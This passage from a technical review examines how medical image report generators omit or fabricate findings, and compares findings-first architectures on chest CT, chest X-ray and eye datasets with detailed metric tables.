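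Maye-Lasserre and colleagues describe an extreme form of this in chest CT, which they call template collapse. The model writes a small number of stock reports that read well but mention few of the patient's abnormalities. The researchers measured repetition by computing an effective number of two-word phrases, which is the number of equally common phrases that would give the same variety. This number was 2,402 for the radiologists' reports. The researchers also compared recall on the rarest and most common quarters of the 18 findings.

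| Generator | Effective two-word phrases | Precision | Recall | Recall, rarest findings | Recall, commonest findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med | 1,393 | 0.303 | 0.166 | 0.058 | 0.300 |
| Reg2RG | 528 | 0.373 | 0.138 | 0.088 | 0.195 |
| CT-CHAT | 392 | 0.493 | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.207 |
| SAMF | 271 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.187 |

SAMF, the most repetitive model, found none of the rarest abnormalities. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because Hulu-Med used more than three times as many phrases as CT-CHAT and had nearly the same recall. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also blame the small CT datasets, the scarcity of positive examples and the weak signal from three-dimensional encoders. Their comparison cannot show how much of the problem comes from next-word training, because the systems differ in many other ways.

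Template collapse mainly causes omissions, but the low precision in the table shows that these reports also contain fabrications. A stock report can mention a common abnormality that the patient does not have. Rare findings are prone to both errors. Quigley and colleagues found that in RadTex's chest X-ray reports, precision was lower for findings that appeared less often in the training data.

The bias towards normal reports seems to conflict with Gemini's bias towards disease when it had no image. Differences in training text could explain both, because hospital archives contain many normal statements, whereas medical images are often put on the web because they show a disease.

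### The perception–report gap

A report model can omit a finding because its image features do not capture the abnormality, or because its decoder does not mention one that they do capture. Lee and colleagues separated these cases with a visual readout, a small classifier trained to predict the 18 CT-RATE findings from a report model's image features without influencing the model itself. If the readout can detect a finding that the report omits, the image features contained the information but the decoder did not include it in the text.

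One direct-report model, a general video model retrained to write CT reports, had a macro-F1 of 0.393 on 3,002 scans. A readout that predicted the findings from the model's features reached 0.603. This comparison favours the readout because it could use the best decision threshold for each finding, estimated from other patients. In a stricter comparison, where the readout marked each finding as present exactly as often as the reports did, its macro-F1 was 0.476.

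About two fifths of the gap (0.083 of 0.210) remains when the number of positive statements is equal, so the reports often name a finding in the wrong patients. The rest appears only when the readout is free to declare findings more often, which means that much of the gap depends on how readily the model states that a finding is present.

In one scan, the reference labels listed calcified arteries, calcified coronary arteries, lung nodules and medical material (the patient had coronary stents). The readout detected all four, but the report described a normal examination. The researchers chose this scan because it showed the contrast clearly. Even so, the readout also indicated a hernia and emphysema, which were not among the reference labels, so a report of everything it detected would have included the four omitted findings but added two apparent fabrications.

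Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCue*, traced the loss through a different CT system. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scan with a finding receives a higher score than a scan without it. The AUROC was 0.848 for the image features, between 0.839 and 0.848 in the language model layers they tested, and 0.739 for the finished report. The drop was similar with another image encoder (0.100) and with a larger language model (0.112). The information therefore survives inside the language model, but some of it is lost when the model writes the report.

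Part of that drop is unavoidable, however, because a report mostly marks a finding as present or absent, while a readout gives a graded score. If the scores for scans with and without a finding follow two bell curves of equal width, reducing each score to yes or no lowers an AUROC of 0.848 to about 0.77, even at the best cut-off.

F1 avoids this problem because it compares yes-or-no answers on both sides. With the best threshold for each finding, the reports scored 0.482. Liang and colleagues report that their remedy raised this to 0.542 and closed 59% of the gap to the readout, which implies that the readout scored about 0.58. The gap is smaller than the one Lee and colleagues found with tuned thresholds, but still substantial.

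Readouts are extra classifiers trained on findings labels, so they show what can be extracted from the features, not necessarily what the report model can use. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose and Describe*, avoided the extra classifier by questioning the report models directly. They asked five models 18 yes-or-no questions about each CT-RATE scan, one per finding, and then asked the same models for a full report on each scan.

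| Model | Questions: precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Report: precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.227 | 0.850 | 0.314 | 0.374 | 0.181 | 0.178 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.337 | 0.279 | 0.206 | 0.394 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Lingshu | 0.275 | 0.593 | 0.246 | 0.286 | 0.054 | 0.071 |
| Hulu-Med | 0.334 | 0.872 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| RadSight | 0.451 | 0.668 | 0.497 | 0.439 | 0.309 | 0.346 |

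Every model scored higher on the questions, by 0.069 to 0.250, but some of these gaps are weak evidence of what the models recognise. About 19% of CT-RATE labels are positive, so answering yes to every question would give a macro-F1 of up to 0.32. CT-CHAT, MedGemma and Lingshu scored no higher than that. Hulu-Med did, with a recall of 0.872, but on average two thirds of its positive answers were wrong.

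RadSight is the most convincing case. Its precision was about the same whether it answered questions or wrote reports, but its recall was more than twice as high on questions, so it could recognise many findings that it left out of its reports. Further training on pairs of scans and reports raised RadSight's report score only to 0.372, and all five models still scored lower on reports than on questions. Hulu-Med and RadSight showed the same gap on abdominal CT, where Hulu-Med's recall fell from 0.781 on questions to 0.040 in reports.

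Wang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a model's decoder gives to each part of its input, in a smaller model of their own. When the model wrote reports directly, 5.0% of its attention went to the image. A version trained to list its findings first gave the image 14.4% while making the list. Attention to an input does not prove that the model used it, but the difference fits the idea that a decoder attends more to its own previous words when it writes running text.

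All three studies use the CT-RATE labels for scoring, and the readouts were also trained on those labels, which may widen the measured gap. This problem affects RadSight's result less if its developers did not train it on the same labels.

### What a list of findings could change

An explicit list could help with some of these causes more than others.

| Cause | Typical error | What a list could do in principle |
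|---|---|---|
| Language patterns replace the image | Fabrications and omissions | Train the model on each finding separately, so that fluent text earns no credit |
| Training reports mention earlier scans | Fabricated comparisons | Leave comparisons out, provided the writer does not add them back |
| Next-word training favours order, style and common sentences | Mostly omissions, especially of rare findings | Make the choice of findings independent of wording, and mark absent findings explicitly |
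| The decoder leaves out recoverable findings | Mostly omissions | Require a decision on every finding before the writing starts |
| The features do not reveal the abnormality | Mostly omissions | Nothing, unless training on the list also improves the features |

The case for predicting the findings first is strongest for the perception–report gap, which Lee and colleagues target by having the model answer yes or no for each finding before it writes the report. The case is weaker for language patterns, because a model that has learned that effusions often accompany enlarged hearts can apply that association to a list as easily as to a paragraph. A list also cannot help with findings it does not cover. The reference report for the scan with the stents mentioned a fatty liver, which is not one of the 18 CT-RATE findings. The version of the model that answered the 18 questions first still described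 the upper abdominal organs as normal.

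## How does a model that predicts its findings first work?

A findings-first system has two parts. A predictor produces an explicit set of findings from the image, and a writer turns that set into a report. Systems differ mainly in how much detail the set can hold and in whether the writer also receives the image.

### The two steps as a formula

Let $I$ be the image, $R$ a report and $F$ a possible set of findings. Seibold and colleagues, who built the X-ray system CheXTR, express the idea as

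$$p(R \mid I) = \sum_{F} p(R \mid F)\, p(F \mid I) \approx p(R \mid \hat F), \qquad \hat F = \arg\max_F\, p(F \mid I)$$

The predictor supplies $p(F \mid I)$, the probability of each set of findings given the image, and the writer supplies $p(R \mid F)$, the probability of each report given a set. In principle, the system would consider every set and weight the resulting reports by the set's probability. But even 18 yes-or-no findings allow $2^{18}$, or 262,144, sets, so the system writes from the most probable one, $\hat F$.

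Writing the report from only the most probable set of findings discards uncertainty. Suppose the predictor gives a pleural effusion a probability of 90% and a rib fracture 30%, and treats the two as independent. The probability is then 63% for the effusion alone, 27% for both, 7% for neither and 3% for the fracture alone. The most probable set contains only the effusion, so the report omits the fracture even though the model predicted the findings first. CheXTR instead includes every finding whose probability reaches a threshold of 25%, so it would include the fracture. An end-to-end generator has no comparable threshold for individual findings.

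The formula also makes an assumption. The exact version is

$$p(R \mid I) = \sum_{F} p(R \mid F, I)\, p(F \mid I)$$

Seibold and colleagues drop $I$ from the writer's term, thereby assuming that the set contains everything the report needs from the image. If the set records an effusion but not its side, the writer must leave the side out or guess. A writer that also receives the image can fill in the side, but it can also contradict the set or add findings that are not in it, which makes it harder to tell whether an error came from the predictor or the writer. Keeping the image from the writer lets Seibold and colleagues test and improve each part separately.

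### From predicted tags to diagnosis prompts

Predicting the findings first is an older idea than today's large language models. *On the Automatic Generation of Medical Imaging Reports* (2017) describes a network that first predicted keywords for an image. It converted the keywords into lists of numbers that represent their meanings and combined these with the image features. One part of the network then chose a topic for each sentence, and another wrote the sentence word by word.

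*A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* (Messina, Pino and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 systems. In two of them, the writer received only predicted tags, without the image, and in two others it received both tags and image features. Five more used ready-made sentences, typically chosen by applying if-then rules to a classifier's output. Such templates could be crude, like one from 2021, cited by Seibold and colleagues, that covered 13 abnormalities but not their location or severity.

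Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *TieNet*, presented an X-ray system that outputs disease labels and a draft report together. This sounds like findings-first generation, but the labels do not guide the text. According to *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019), which includes a re-implementation, TieNet calculates the labels from the decoder's internal states and attention maps, so it needs the decoder's output before it can classify. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss $L_C$ and the report loss $L_R$:

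$$L = \alpha L_C + (1-\alpha) L_R$$

Learning to classify may improve the features that both tasks share. But if the classifier detects an effusion, nothing makes the report mention it.

In *PromptMRG*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2023) fed the classifier's output into the report generator. They had found that an ordinary disease classifier scored higher on findings than most published report generators, which suggested that the generators were not using all the diagnostic information in the images. *RaDialog* (2023) applied the same idea to a large language model.

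### Labels in the writer's input

PromptMRG adds a classification branch to the usual encoder and decoder. It drafts a report in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the X-ray into features.
2. A retrieval model finds the 21 training reports that best match the X-ray, and the branch combines their features with those of the image.
3. For each of 18 findings, the branch chooses positive, negative, uncertain or blank, the same four options that CheXbert uses.
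4. The system converts each choice into one of four special tokens, which are artificial words added to the decoder's vocabulary.
5. The decoder writes the report. It has access to the image features, the 18 tokens and the words already on the page.

RaDialog represents findings as ordinary text instead of special tokens. A separately trained classifier predicts the CheXpert findings. According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a single prompt then combines the image features, the predicted findings and an instruction to write a report. Vicuna-7B, a general language model adapted to X-ray reports, writes the report.

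*Dia-LLaMA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to chest CT. For each disease, it stores two prototypes, learned lists of numbers that represent typical scans with and without the disease. It summarises a new scan using weights specific to that disease and checks which prototype the summary resembles more. It then writes the diagnosis as a sentence, such as "The enlarged cardio mediastinum is present in this image". The language model LLaMA2-7B receives these sentences together with the image features.

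The two groups reached different conclusions about the best format. Jin and colleagues found special tokens marginally better than text (F1 of 0.451 against 0.446). Chen and colleagues found that text worked best (0.372), while special tokens (0.340) did slightly worse than no diagnosis (0.345). They suggest that a large language model already has good representations of ordinary words but has to learn the meaning of new tokens from scratch. Their model probably had little opportunity to learn this, since they trained on only about 1,440 scans and adjusted just 0.06% of its parameters.

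Both groups also tried passing on internal features instead of a stated diagnosis. PromptMRG gave its decoder the features from just before the classification step, and Dia-LLaMA gave its language model the selected prototypes. In both cases the reports scored lower than reports generated without a diagnosis. The information was of little use to the decoder unless it was stated explicitly.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Bootstrapped Targeted Finding Guidance for Factual MLLM-based Medical Report Generation*, present a simple version called Fact-Flow. A classifier predicts whether each finding is present, and the system lists the positive ones after the words "The image shows the following findings:". It then prompts a second model to write a report based on the list and the image. Because the two models are separate, the method works with different report-writing models, and Yang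 and colleagues tried three.

To see what such a list contributes, return to the invented patient with a mildly enlarged heart, a small right pleural effusion, an 8 mm nodule in the left upper lung and a fracture of the right sixth rib. Suppose that the classifier recognises everything its labels can express. With CheXbert's 14 labels, the writer would receive this list:

> cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, lung lesion, fracture

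From the list and the image, it might write:

> There is a small right pleural effusion.

The effusion comes from the list, but the writer has to get "small" and "right" from the image. If it wrote "left", the sentence would still agree with the list. In a real Fact-Flow example, the classifier's labels for one X-ray were "pulmonary tuberculosis" and "secondary (post-primary) pulmonary tuberculosis", with no location, so the writer had to supply it. The writer placed the disease in the right upper lung, while the reference report placed it in the right upper and middle lung.

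Yang and colleagues train the writer with labels taken from the reference report, which match the text it has to produce. After training, it instead receives the classifier's predictions, some of which are wrong. The writer is therefore never trained to reject a false label, even though it also receives the image, which might reveal the mistake.

### Entities and relations

A list of names leaves out how the parts of a finding are related. *Multimodal Generation of Radiology Reports using Knowledge-Grounded Extraction of Entities and Relations* (Dalla Serra, Clackett and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list with triples, each consisting of two terms and the relation between them. It keeps RadGraph's three relations (modifies, suggests and is located at) and adds a fourth for a finding's status.

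One of their examples is an X-ray whose report describes extremely low lung volumes and an opacity (a pale area) at the base of the right lung. The report adds that there is no pneumothorax and no large pleural effusion. The system represents this as seven triples, grouped here by the term they describe:

| Term | What its triples record |
|---|---|
| lung | "low" and "volume" both modify it |
| opacity | its location is "right" and "base" |
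| effusion | its location is "pleural", and its status is "absent" |
| pneumothorax | its status is "absent" |

The triples omit "extremely" and "large". Omitting "large" changes the meaning, because "no large pleural effusion" allows for a small one, whereas the triple rules out any effusion. The triples also do not number individual findings, so if a patient had an opacity in each lung and only one was dense, "dense modifies opacity" would not show which.

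The system consists of two encoder-decoder networks that the researchers train separately. The first generates the triples from the X-ray and, in one version, the doctor's reason for ordering it. The second writes the report from the X-ray and the triples. Because correct triples contain almost everything the report needs, the second network could learn to ignore the X-ray. Dalla Serra and colleagues therefore hide a random 40% of the triples during training, so that the network has to recover the missing information from the image. This trains it to handle incomplete lists, but not lists that contain false findings.

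The first network writes its triples one after another and learns by predicting the next word. Training therefore still penalises a correct triple in the wrong place, as ordinary report training does with sentences.

### A set of findings in any order

CheXTR removes the order from the training of the predictor. It describes each finding by a name, presence, certainty, severity and location. The vocabulary has 5,264 names, and the location can cover any of 187 regions of the body. If CheXTR predicted everything correctly for the invented patient, it would produce this set:

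| Name | Presence | Certainty | Severity | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | present | definite | mild | heart |
| Pleural effusion | present | definite | mild | base of right lung |
| Nodule | present | definite | not stated | upper zone of left lung |
| Fracture | present | definite | not stated | right sixth rib |

The set now records the side of the effusion and the site of the fracture, but it has no field for the nodule's 8 mm diameter.

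The predictor has 70 "queries", which are learned slots that can each hold one finding. Every query examines the image features and outputs the probability that it holds a finding at all, a probability for each name, and probabilities for the regions and other attributes. During training, an algorithm pairs the queries with the findings in the reference report. Pairing query $i$ with finding $f$ costs

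$$M(i,f) = -\log g_i - \log p_i(n_f) + 3\,\ell_{\text{loc}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability that the query holds a finding, $p_i(n_f)$ is the probability it gives to the correct name, and $\ell_{\text{loc}}$ measures the error in location. The algorithm chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost.

Suppose that one query gives "effusion" a probability of 0.8 and "nodule" 0.1, while a second gives "effusion" 0.1 and "nodule" 0.7. If the other terms are equal, pairing the first query with an effusion and the second with a nodule gives a loss of $-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.7 = 0.58$. The reverse pairing gives $-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.1 = 4.61$. The algorithm picks the pairing with the lower loss, regardless of which finding the radiologist mentioned first. Training then improves each paired query's prediction of its own finding and adjusts the unpaired queries to predict no finding.

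Several queries may still detect the same finding, and the same finding may also appear in both a frontal and a side view. A small network called the resolver merges these duplicates and selects which findings to keep. It can keep two findings with the same name, but with the settings that worked best on validation data, it keeps only one. If a patient has a nodule in each lung, the resolver could therefore drop one. Repeated names occur in 18% of the frontal training images.

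The writer never receives the image. Seibold and colleagues offer two versions, a fixed template and a small language model. The template writes one sentence per finding, ordered by body region. It turns uncertainty into phrases such as "possible" and adds up to three normal statements, depending on what the set contains. For the invented patient, its rules would produce roughly this report:

> Nodule in the left upper lung zone. Mild right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Fracture of the right sixth rib. No focal consolidation. No pneumothorax.

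The template adds the last two sentences, which state that there is no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and no pneumothorax, because the set contains neither. If the predictor had given pneumothorax a probability of 20%, just below the threshold, the report would still state that there was none. A template cannot add an abnormality that is missing from the set, but when the predictor misses one, the template can produce a false statement that it is absent.

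The alternative writer is a language model with two billion parameters. It receives the findings as numbered lines, each with a confidence score, and writes more natural prose than the template. For the second line above, it might write "There is a small right pleural effusion" and cite line 2. A reader can trace the citation to the predicted finding and the region of the image. Seibold and colleagues train this writer on reports paired with the findings extracted from them, so it too learns mostly from lists that match the text. Unlike the template, it can add details that are not in the list, such as a measurement or a change since an earlier scan.

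### Yes-or-no answers before the report

Lee and colleagues use a single model for both steps. Their "decision-first" system adapts a general video model to chest CT, treating up to 384 slices of the scan as frames. Its decoder generates one continuous sequence, starting with a yes or no for each of the 18 CT-RATE findings, always in the same order. It then generates a structured description, which gives the name, status and region of each finding and a short supporting phrase, and finally the report.

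If $z$ stands for the image features, $d$ for the answers, $s$ for the description and $r$ for the report, the model computes

$$p(d,s,r \mid z) = p(d \mid z)\; p(s \mid z,d)\; p(r \mid z,d,s)$$

The image features appear in every term, so the decoder can still use the scan while it writes the report. The single set of findings comes from the model's own answers, not from an outside classifier.

Every answer is one token, so training can correct each decision at a specific token. The training target includes an explicit "no" even for a finding that the reference report does not mention. Lee and colleagues also give correct "yes" answers extra weight in training, which makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

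The model's answer to each question can depend on its earlier answers, so a learned association, such as the one between enlarged hearts and effusions, can still produce a wrong "yes".

The actual system works only on CT, but imagine an X-ray version with the same 18 questions. For the invented patient, its correct answers would be:

> Cardiomegaly: yes. Lung nodule: yes. Pleural effusion: yes. All 15 others: no.

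The description might then record a pleural effusion as present on the right, with the phrase "small right pleural effusion". The report could say:

> A small pleural effusion is present on the right side.

None of the 18 questions is about fractures, so no "yes" answer would prompt the decoder to mention the broken rib. The decoder could still describe it from the image.

### Where the training labels come from

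All these systems need training images with known findings. Paying doctors to label hundreds of thousands of images would be very expensive, so researchers extract the findings from existing reports. For chest X-rays they can use a labeler called CheXbert, but many other kinds of image have no such labeler, or even an agreed list of findings. Fact-Flow uses the language model GPT-5 mini to create both the list and the labels.

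The first step is to build the vocabulary. The language model receives the training reports in batches of 200 and extracts the important concepts from each batch, including diseases, visible abnormalities, locations and degrees of severity. The lists from different batches overlap and may contain both "pleural effusion" and "fluid in the pleural space", so the language model merges them in rounds, combining synonyms and deleting duplicates, until one list of labels remains. It then goes through the reports again and marks which labels apply to each, including findings that a report only implies. Finally, the researchers drop every label that applies to fewer than 15 reports.

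This left 7 labels for a collection of tuberculosis X-rays and 42 for a collection of eye images. The tuberculosis set has only 561 training reports, so a finding must appear in at least 2.7% of them to keep its label. For the 1,854 eye cases, the minimum is 0.8%. Yang and colleagues point out that critical findings can occur in fewer than 1% of cases. In the tuberculosis data, such a finding would appear in at most five reports and lose its label. The filter gives the classifier enough examples of each label, but it excludes the rare findings that report generators already tend to omit.

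An ophthalmologist checked the eye labels. In a sample of 50 reports, the vocabulary covered all the key information and the language model had assigned the correct labels every time. With a sample of 50, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The ophthalmologist judged 80% of the labels valid and clear enough to decide, 15% valid but dependent on context, and 5% too general. Yang and colleagues report no equivalent check of the tuberculosis labels.

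The other systems get their labels in different ways:

| System | Source of training labels | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| PromptMRG | CheXbert, with the language model Vicuna-13B for four extra findings | 18 findings, each positive, negative, uncertain or blank |
| Dia-LLaMA | CheXbert, applied to CT reports | 14 findings, each present or absent |
| Triples | RadGraph, a second extraction program and a physician's list of synonyms | Findings, their status, location and description |
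| CheXTR | A language model trained to extract findings from single sentences | Name, presence, certainty, severity and location |
| Decision-first | CT-RATE's labels, with GPT-5 mini for the description | 18 yes-or-no answers and a structured description |

More detailed labels require more decisions about what a report means. For "opacity, likely atelectasis", CheXTR's rules record a definite opacity and a probable atelectasis at the same site. If a report mentions a nodule without giving a side, the rules assign the nodule to both lungs. This avoids choosing a side arbitrarily, but it may teach the predictor to mark both lungs when only one has a nodule. The language model that applies these rules to the training reports also makes mistakes. On sentences from patients it had not trained on, its F1 was 0.856 for getting a finding's name, presence and location all correct.

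Even a perfect extraction program would miss findings that the reports omit. When a radiologist leaves out an old rib fracture, Fact-Flow's classifier learns that the fracture label does not apply to that image. CheXTR learns much the same thing, because a query that detects the fracture has no match in the reference report, so training pushes it towards "no finding".

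## Are reports more accurate when the findings are predicted first?

In most direct comparisons, reports agree better with the radiologist's findings when the model predicts the findings first, mainly because the reports omit less. Predicting first has generally not reduced fabricated findings, and on chest CT it seems to have increased them.

The most informative comparisons are between versions of the same model trained on the same data, with and without the findings step. Comparisons between systems from different research groups are much weaker evidence because those systems also differ in size, training data and image encoder.

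### Matched models on chest CT

Lee and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general video model, on the same 47,118 CT-RATE volumes from 19,999 patients for the same number of steps. One version wrote only the report. Another wrote a structured description of the findings before the report. The decision-first version answered the 18 yes-or-no questions, then wrote the description and the report. RadBERT extracted the labels from the finished report alone, so a correct answer counted only if the report reflected it.

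| | Report only | Description first | Decisions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 of the reports | 0.393 | 0.545 | 0.628 |
| Macro-F1 of the visual readout | 0.603 | 0.614 | 0.628 |
| CRG | 0.424 | 0.497 | 0.560 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.279 | 0.235 | 0.237 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| RadGraph F1 (newer version) | 0.237 | 0.193 | 0.191 |

The description raised macro-F1 by 0.152, and the yes-or-no answers raised it by another 0.083, with a 95% interval of 0.071 to 0.095. The interval reflects differences between patients, not between training runs. The answers improved F1 for all 18 findings. It rose most for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm, from 0.294 to 0.542, and least for cardiomegaly, from 0.654 to 0.660.

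Most of the overall gain came from reporting abnormalities that the image features already contained. From the report-only to the decision-first version, the reports improved by 0.235, while the readout improved by only 0.025. The decision-first reports scored as high as the readout of the same model's features, so the perception–report gap had closed on these 18 findings.

The report-only version had described the scan of the patient with coronary stents as normal. The description-first version mentioned the stents but stated that there were no lung nodules, while the decision-first version reported all four labeled findings. On another scan, the decision-first version correctly reported atelectasis in the left lung, which the report-only version had missed. It also reported atelectasis in the right lung, where the reference report described none, but the label score still counts the report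 as fully correct.

Two features of the experiment could make the list look more useful than it is. First, the report-only version learned only from report text, while the other two also learned from CT-RATE's labels or from descriptions that GPT-5 mini wrote using those labels. Part of the gain may come from learning how RadBERT assigns labels. Second, training for the decision-first version gave extra weight to correct "yes" answers, so its lead over the description-first version does not come from the list alone.

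That lead is mostly in recall, which rose from 0.57 to about 0.71, while precision rose from 0.54 to about 0.57. Lee and colleagues describe the report-only version's recall as low.

Wang and colleagues ran a simpler test on five medical models. They trained each model to write CT-RATE reports, then trained it again on the same scans and reports, adding only a list of the positive findings to the start of the target text.

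| Model | Precision: report only | Findings first | Recall: report only | Findings first | Macro-F1: report only | Findings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.397 | 0.439 | 0.151 | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.507 | 0.195 | 0.289 | 0.198 | 0.323 |
| Lingshu | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.178 | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.308 |
| Hulu-Med | 0.538 | 0.574 | 0.332 | 0.429 | 0.377 | 0.450 |
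| RadSight | 0.438 | 0.453 | 0.337 | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.422 |

Macro-F1 rose in all five models, by 0.050 to 0.130, when they predicted the findings first. On average, recall rose by 0.10 but precision by only 0.01, and Lingshu's precision fell substantially. Predicting first narrowed the gap between RadSight's scores on reports and on direct questions, but its reports still scored lower (0.422 against 0.497).

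The effect was largest in a model that Wang and colleagues built, which had no earlier training on medical questions. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.159 to 0.390, its precision from 0.376 to 0.457, and its recall from 0.151 to 0.390. The five medical models may have gained less because their earlier training already included naming findings.

Results on abdominal CT were more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested three models on 30 abdominal findings, and macro-F1 rose by between 0.017 and 0.057. Recall rose by 0.134 for Hulu-Med and 0.087 for RadSight, while their precision fell slightly, by 0.016 and 0.024. Merlin's precision rose from 0.245 to 0.322 but its recall fell from 0.291 to 0.264, so a list of predicted findings does not always make a model report more.

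### Matched models on chest X-rays

Seibold and colleagues built an end-to-end control for CheXTR that writes the report directly from the image, without first predicting a set of findings. Both systems use the same image encoder and the same two-billion-parameter language model, and both trained on the same 172,820 frontal X-rays. The researchers tested them on 2,346 MIMIC-CXR studies and on 3,198 studies from OpenI, which neither system had trained on.

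| | MIMIC-CXR: micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | GREEN | OpenI: micro-F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end control | 0.540 | 0.352 | 0.309 | 0.528 | 0.526 |
| CheXTR, language-model writer | 0.606 | 0.403 | 0.320 | 0.549 | 0.586 |
| CheXTR, template | 0.626 | 0.409 | 0.289 | 0.556 | 0.510 |

The control seems to have been trained enough for a fair comparison. It trained for 29 hours, compared with 15 for CheXTR's predictor on the same kind of hardware, and its validation loss stopped improving halfway through. Circularity is also less of a concern here than on CT-RATE, because CheXbert is a fairly independent check on CheXTR.

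However, CheXTR's predictor learned from the name, location and severity of each finding and from masks of the relevant body regions, while the control learned only from report text. The experiment therefore tests the findings-first design together with this extra supervision.

The advantage was also smaller at other hospitals. On OpenI, the language-model writer's micro-F1 was 0.021 higher than the control's, about a third of the difference on MIMIC-CXR, and the 95% intervals of the two scores overlap.

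Seibold and colleagues also compared the names of the findings directly. CheXTR's predicted findings had a micro-F1 of 0.488, against 0.364 for the findings extracted from the control's reports. This larger lead is less trustworthy, because the reference was Claude's reading of the test reports, and Claude's readings also shaped CheXTR's training labels. The program that produced those labels also extracted the findings from the control's reports, so the program's mistakes could lower the control's score.

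A simpler method, which looks up similar training X-rays and copies the findings they have in common, scored 0.413, better than the control. An ordinary classifier with CheXTR's encoder and training data scored 0.480. So almost all of CheXTR's lead on finding names comes from training a model to recognise findings, and very little from predicting them as an unordered set.

For the control, Seibold and colleagues report only F1, which does not distinguish omissions from fabrications. In an older experiment on MIMIC-CXR, Jin and colleagues also reported precision and recall, which do distinguish them. When they added the predicted diagnoses to PromptMRG's decoder, precision rose from 0.430 to 0.487, recall from 0.368 to 0.461 and F1 from 0.370 to 0.444. The balance between precision and recall was more even than on CT.

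The extra classification training alone probably does not explain PromptMRG's gain, since passing on the classifier's internal features instead of its diagnoses did not help. But CheXbert supplied most of the training labels and also scored the reports, so the gain may partly reflect CheXbert's errors.

### Fact-Flow on tuberculosis and eye images

Yang and colleagues tested Fact-Flow on chest X-rays from a tuberculosis collection. They trained three multimodal models to write reports with and without Fact-Flow's list of findings in the prompt. They scored the reports with RadFact because using the labeler that produced the training data would have been circular.

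| Model | Precision: direct | Fact-Flow | Recall: direct | Fact-Flow | F1: direct | Fact-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.242 | 0.307 | 0.213 | 0.304 | 0.227 | 0.306 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.015 | 0.236 | 0.029 | 0.283 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.000 | 0.202 |

Only the MedGemma comparison is informative, because the other two models barely described the images without the list of predicted findings. Qwen2.5-VL's few supported statements were all correct but covered only 1.5% of what the reference reports contained, and LLaVA-Med got nothing right. Almost any change that made these models describe the images would have produced a large gain. Their failure may have more to do with the small training set of 561 X-rays than with end-to-end generation in general.

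MedGemma's own gain is plausible but uncertain. In the two examples Yang and colleagues print, the direct version wrote only "bilateral PTB", meaning tuberculosis in both lungs. One patient had disease only on the right. The other had a large cavity and a pleural effusion, and the direct version mentioned neither. Fact-Flow placed the first patient's disease on the correct side and reported both of the second patient's findings.

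But the test set has only 160 images. If each reference report contained one statement to check, the 95% interval around Fact-Flow's recall of 0.304 would run from about 0.23 to 0.38, and the direct version's recall of 0.213 would have a similar margin of error.

Fact-Flow also adds a second image encoder, DINOv3, for the classifier, while the direct version has only the encoder built into MedGemma. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better image features rather than from predicting the findings first. To measure the effect of the predicted findings alone, Yang and colleagues would have needed a control that received DINOv3's features but not the findings.

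Qwen2.5-VL wrote more accurate reports when it had the image as well as the list of predicted labels. Precision rose from 0.266 with the labels alone to 0.354 with both, and recall rose from 0.176 to 0.236.

Yang and colleagues tested Fact-Flow on 515 ophthalmology cases, each with three kinds of retinal image and a report in Chinese. Fact-Flow raised BLEU-4 for all three models, for example from 0.451 to 0.557 for Qwen2.5-VL. They measured only text overlap because there was no established measure of factual accuracy for such reports, so the results cannot show whether the reports contained fewer fabrications or omissions.

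### Weaker and mixed results

Giving a report generator predicted findings does not guarantee that it will perform well. RaDialog puts a classifier's findings into the prompt of a large language model. In Seibold and colleagues' comparison of ten existing generators, its micro-F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 0.545, below CheXOne (0.592), CheXagent-2 (0.580) and MAIRA-2 (0.551), none of which receives predicted findings. It ranked somewhat higher on macro-F1, third of the ten with 0.359. On OpenI its micro-F1 was 0.433, barely above the 0.420 obtained by using the same normal report for every image.

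This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the findings first, because CheXOne trained on roughly 1.2 million X-rays, several times as many as RaDialog, and RaDialog's language model is older. To tell whether predicting the findings first helped RaDialog, we would need to compare it with a version that lacks the classifier. The ranking does show that a large end-to-end model can outperform a findings-first system trained on less data.

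An entry in the BioNLP 2024 shared task, a competition in generating chest X-ray reports, is inconclusive for the same reason. In *CID at RRG24*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2024) used RadGraph to derive 114 labels from training reports, many of which combine an observation with a body part. Their system predicted these labels from the image and put up to ten of them in an opening sentence, and the decoder wrote the rest of the report from there. They report that the system ranked in the middle. Its CheXbert F1 for findings sections was 51.1% on the public test set and 50.5% on the hidden one.

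The experiment had no control without labels, and the system used only one image per examination. The researchers also stopped training early to meet the deadline. The predicted labels may also explain the result. For findings labeled as present, the classifier's precision was 76% but its recall was only 40%, so the decoder's opening sentence left out most of them. Such an incomplete list can do little to prevent omissions unless the decoder recovers the rest from the image.

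Reports that recovered more findings sometimes had lower text-agreement scores. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the report-only version omitted the most findings but had the highest BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1. PromptMRG's diagnoses also lowered its BLEU-4 from 0.116 to 0.106.

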